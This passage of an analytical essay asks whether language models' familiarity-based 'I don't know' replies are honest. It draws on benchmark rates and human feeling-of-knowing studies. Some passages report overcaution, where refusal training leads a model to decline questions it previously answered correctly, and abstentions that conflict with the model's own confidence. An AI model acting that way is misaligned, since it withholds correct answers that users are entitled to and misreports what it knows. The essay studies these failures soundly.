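- the refusal rate, which is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines without an instruction to do so;
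- the answer rate, which is the share of known questions that it answers correctly, where a question counts as known if the model gets it right over repeated samples;
- the self-knowledge rate, which is the share of all answerable questions that the model either knows and gets right or doesn't know and declines.

The last rate measures knowledge as well as self-knowledge. A model that knew 70% of the answers and never declined would score 70%. A model that knew 30%, answered those correctly and declined half of the rest would score only 65%, even though it admitted ignorance far more often. GPT-4o had the highest self-knowledge rate of the nine models, at 51%, but Chern and colleagues found that such high rates came mainly from answering more questions correctly and hardly at all from admitting ignorance.

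The refusal rate comes from SelfAware and similar sets, so it has the same weakness as other tests whose questions nobody can answer. GPT-3.5, the oldest OpenAI model tested, declined only 9% and 6% of the questions in the two sets about nonexistent things, even though noticing that these questions looked unfamiliar would have been enough to decline them.

### The argument that familiarity is not enough

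The case against calling familiarity-based abstention honest has three premises:

1. "I don't know" reports something about the speaker's own state.
2. A report of a state is honest only if it depends on that state.
3. When a model abstains by familiarity, its "I don't know" depends on something that usually accompanies a lack of knowledge, and not on the lack itself.

The first premise is true of the phrase's ordinary meaning, but models decline in many other words. Yang and colleagues count both "I'm not able to" and "I'm not familiar with" as signs of abstention. If a model declines because it doesn't recognise a village, "I'm not familiar with that village" describes its state accurately, while "I don't know when it was founded" is a stronger claim. Changing the wording could therefore make abstaining by familiarity more honest. Yona and colleagues similarly recommend that models trace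 why they are uncertain and choose their words to match, so that an ambiguous question gets a different reply from a forgotten fact.

It is also unclear which state the speaker should report. Whether a model's answer would be correct depends on the facts as well as on the model. Yona and colleagues therefore use a different standard, faithful uncertainty. In their sense, a model is uncertain to the extent that it would give conflicting answers if asked repeatedly, and it is faithful if its words convey that uncertainty. Suppose a model wrongly names Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace in 19 of 20 tries. It can give that answer confidently and still be faithful, and Yona and colleagues would call the error an "honest mistake". If it names a different city each time it is asked where Brenda Johnston was born, it should hedge or decline to answer.

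By this standard, a model may sometimes answer wrongly about a familiar subject without being dishonest. That excuses some of the associated hallucinations that refusal training failed to prevent, but probably not all of them, since Llama's sampled answers agreed with each other somewhat less often on those questions than on the ones it got right. Consistency is also an imperfect sign of knowledge, because a model that knows nothing about a person may give the same common surname or large city every time.

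The second premise is too strong if honesty only means sincerity. A student who has failed every chemistry test might say "I don't know" to a new chemistry question without thinking about it. The student means it and is probably right. But they would have said the same about the one chemical fact they remembered, so we learn little from the reply about whether they know a particular fact. A reply must depend on what the speaker knows to be informative or to show self-knowledge, but it can be sincere without that.

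A report also doesn't have to depend on a state directly. A mercury thermometer responds to temperature only through the height of its mercury column, and we accept its reading because that height changes with the temperature. The third premise depends on whether familiarity changes when knowledge does. The two usually rise together, but not in cases like that of Marie Curie's landlord. Surface cues do worse on this test because they stay the same whatever the model learns.

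### People use familiarity too

Psychologists have studied a similar question in people through the "feeling of knowing", the sense that one knows an answer before recalling it. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, showed people arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27, repeating some until the participants had learned the answers. For each problem, participants had 850 milliseconds to choose whether to recall the answer or calculate it. If they chose recall, they had to begin answering within 1.4 seconds, and a correct answer in that time earned far more than a correct answer they had calculated.

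Participants usually chose well. But when a familiar pair of numbers appeared with a different operation, such as addition in place of multiplication, they were just as likely to think they knew the answer. Their feeling of knowing tracked how often they had seen the parts of a problem more closely than whether they knew its answer. This closely resembles a model that answers a question because the name in it is familiar.

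The participants might instead have mistaken the altered problem for the original and begun to recall the original's answer. Schunn, Reder and colleagues tested this in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (1997). They showed 25 people some problems many times, but on five of every seven occasions they cleared the screen right after the participant made the choice. The problems became familiar, but the participants got little practice with the answers. Their choices still followed how familiar the problem was, not whether an answer was available.

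Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, used pairs of words to separate the familiarity of a cue from the ability to recall its answer. Seeing the first word beforehand strengthened people's feeling that they knew the second but didn't improve recall. When people generated the second word themselves instead of reading it, they recalled it better, but their feeling of knowing it didn't change. The results were less clear in a later experiment with general-knowledge questions, where earlier exposure to the answer also strengthened the feeling.

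In *How Do We Know That We Know?*, Koriat (1993) argues instead that the feeling of knowing depends on how much comes to mind, and how easily, when a person tries to remember. Participants memorised strings of four letters, such as TLBN, and later reported as many letters as they could. They then rated how likely they were to recognise the full string. Their ratings rose with the number of letters they reported, including wrong ones.

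Koriat also ran a version of the outsider test. A rule that predicted recognition whenever a participant had reported at least three letters was right 72% of the time. The participants' own ratings, split at each person's median, were right 61% of the time. Koriat concludes that people have no privileged access to what is in their memory and have to infer it. But the rule used letters that participants had produced from memory, whereas an outsider reads only the question. The result shows that people judged their memory by what they retrieved from it, which still reflected what each person had stored.

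The inference worked because most of what came to mind was right. Between 83% and 92% of the reported letters were correct, depending on how many a participant reported. The inference fails on questions that bring wrong answers to mind. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) reports that when Israeli participants were asked which US state Yale University is in, none answered correctly, but 42% gave a wrong answer, naming nine different states. Those who named no state still had an unduly strong feeling that they knew. *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (Koriat, 1995) also found, across general-knowledge questions, that this feeling grew with how readily a question brought answers to mind, regardless of whether people could later recognise the right one.

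People may notice some errors in what they recall. Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*, note that earlier studies disagreed about whether the accuracy of partial memories affects the feeling of knowing. Koriat's own participants gave somewhat higher ratings when the letters they recalled were correct, perhaps because those letters came to mind more easily.

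Koriat and Levy-Sadot combine the two accounts. Familiarity first determines whether a person searches memory at all, and what the search brings up then shapes the feeling of knowing. If a question seems unfamiliar, the person may say "I don't know" without much of a search, which is often sensible. *Knowing we know before we know* (Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber, 2009) repeated the arithmetic task. People chose recall more often for problems they had seen more often, and they also succeeded more often when they did.

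### Mistaken, dishonest or neither?

If someone says "I don't know" about an unfamiliar village and later remembers reading about it, we wouldn't call them dishonest, because they sincerely misjudged their memory. It would be unfair to hold a language model to a stricter standard just because its judgment also rests on familiarity.

But the comparison excuses a model only if it has no better evidence than familiarity. A person who recognises a name can search their memory, find nothing and admit it. A model may also have a better signal and fail to act on it. GPT-4o's confidence separated its right and wrong answers much better than its abstentions did, so some of its replies conflicted with information it already had, which is a failure of self-expression. A model that has only familiarity to go on has a failure of self-knowledge instead, and more training in how to express uncertainty won't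 fix it.

Neither failure is lying, because lying requires an intention to mislead. Yang and colleagues exclude lying from their study because they assume that models seldom give wrong information when they know the answer, unless their prompt or training encourages it. But calling the model sincere is a stretch, because a sincere person means what they say, and a trained "I don't know" may be only the response that earned the most reward. It is safer to describe abstention by familiarity as a useful but incomplete report of what the model knows. Such abstention falls short of honesty if honesty includes self-knowledge, as the common definitions require.

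### What this means for users and developers

Abstention by familiarity shifts the remaining errors toward familiar subjects. In the 1,000-question example, all 50 errors left by the obscurity rule were about famous subjects. Users can check facts about famous subjects fairly easily, but they may see less need to, especially if the model has just declined a question about someone obscure.

The rule also withholds what the model knows about obscure subjects, where users have fewer other sources. Yona and colleagues suggest that models hedge their answers to such questions instead of declining. If a model is right 60% of the time on some group of questions, declining them all withholds the correct answers along with the errors. A hedged answer such as "I think it was 1974, but I'm not sure" keeps the information and warns the user. The benefit depends on how often the model is right. In the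 example, only 10% of its answers about obscure subjects were correct, so most hedged answers would have been wrong.

Hedging instead of refusing leaves the underlying problem in place. Yona and colleagues warn that a model may learn a rule such as "always hedge when the prompt contains rare entities" without using information about its own state. Its hedges would then be as uninformative about particular facts as refusals based on the same rule.

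They also warn that training a model to decline questions about rare subjects often makes it evasive about well-known ones and less helpful with other work, such as coding. Yang and colleagues found little sign of wider harm. On requests such as summaries and creative writing, GPT-4 rated their model's helpfulness 8.62 out of 10 before training with the Multisample method and 8.56 after. That test didn't measure which facts the model stopped sharing, and on Non-AmbigQA the same method led it to decline about a quarter of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

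A model that sometimes says "I don't know" also gives users a reason to trust the answers it does give. When a person readily admits ignorance, we take their other answers as claims to know. This inference is weak for a model that abstains by familiarity. In the example, 90% of that model's answers about famous subjects were right, the same share as if it had never abstained, so a user who already knew the subject was famous would learn nothing from the fact that it answered. With the tracking model, about 99% of the answers about famous subjects would have been right, so the same user would learn something from the fact that it answered.

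If a model declines 99% of questions about invented names and still answers questions about real ones, its developer can fairly claim that it rarely makes things up about names it doesn't recognise. That ability is valuable, and many models lack it. But it doesn't justify telling users that the model admits when it doesn't know an answer, because users will rely on that claim most when they ask about people and places the model has certainly heard of.
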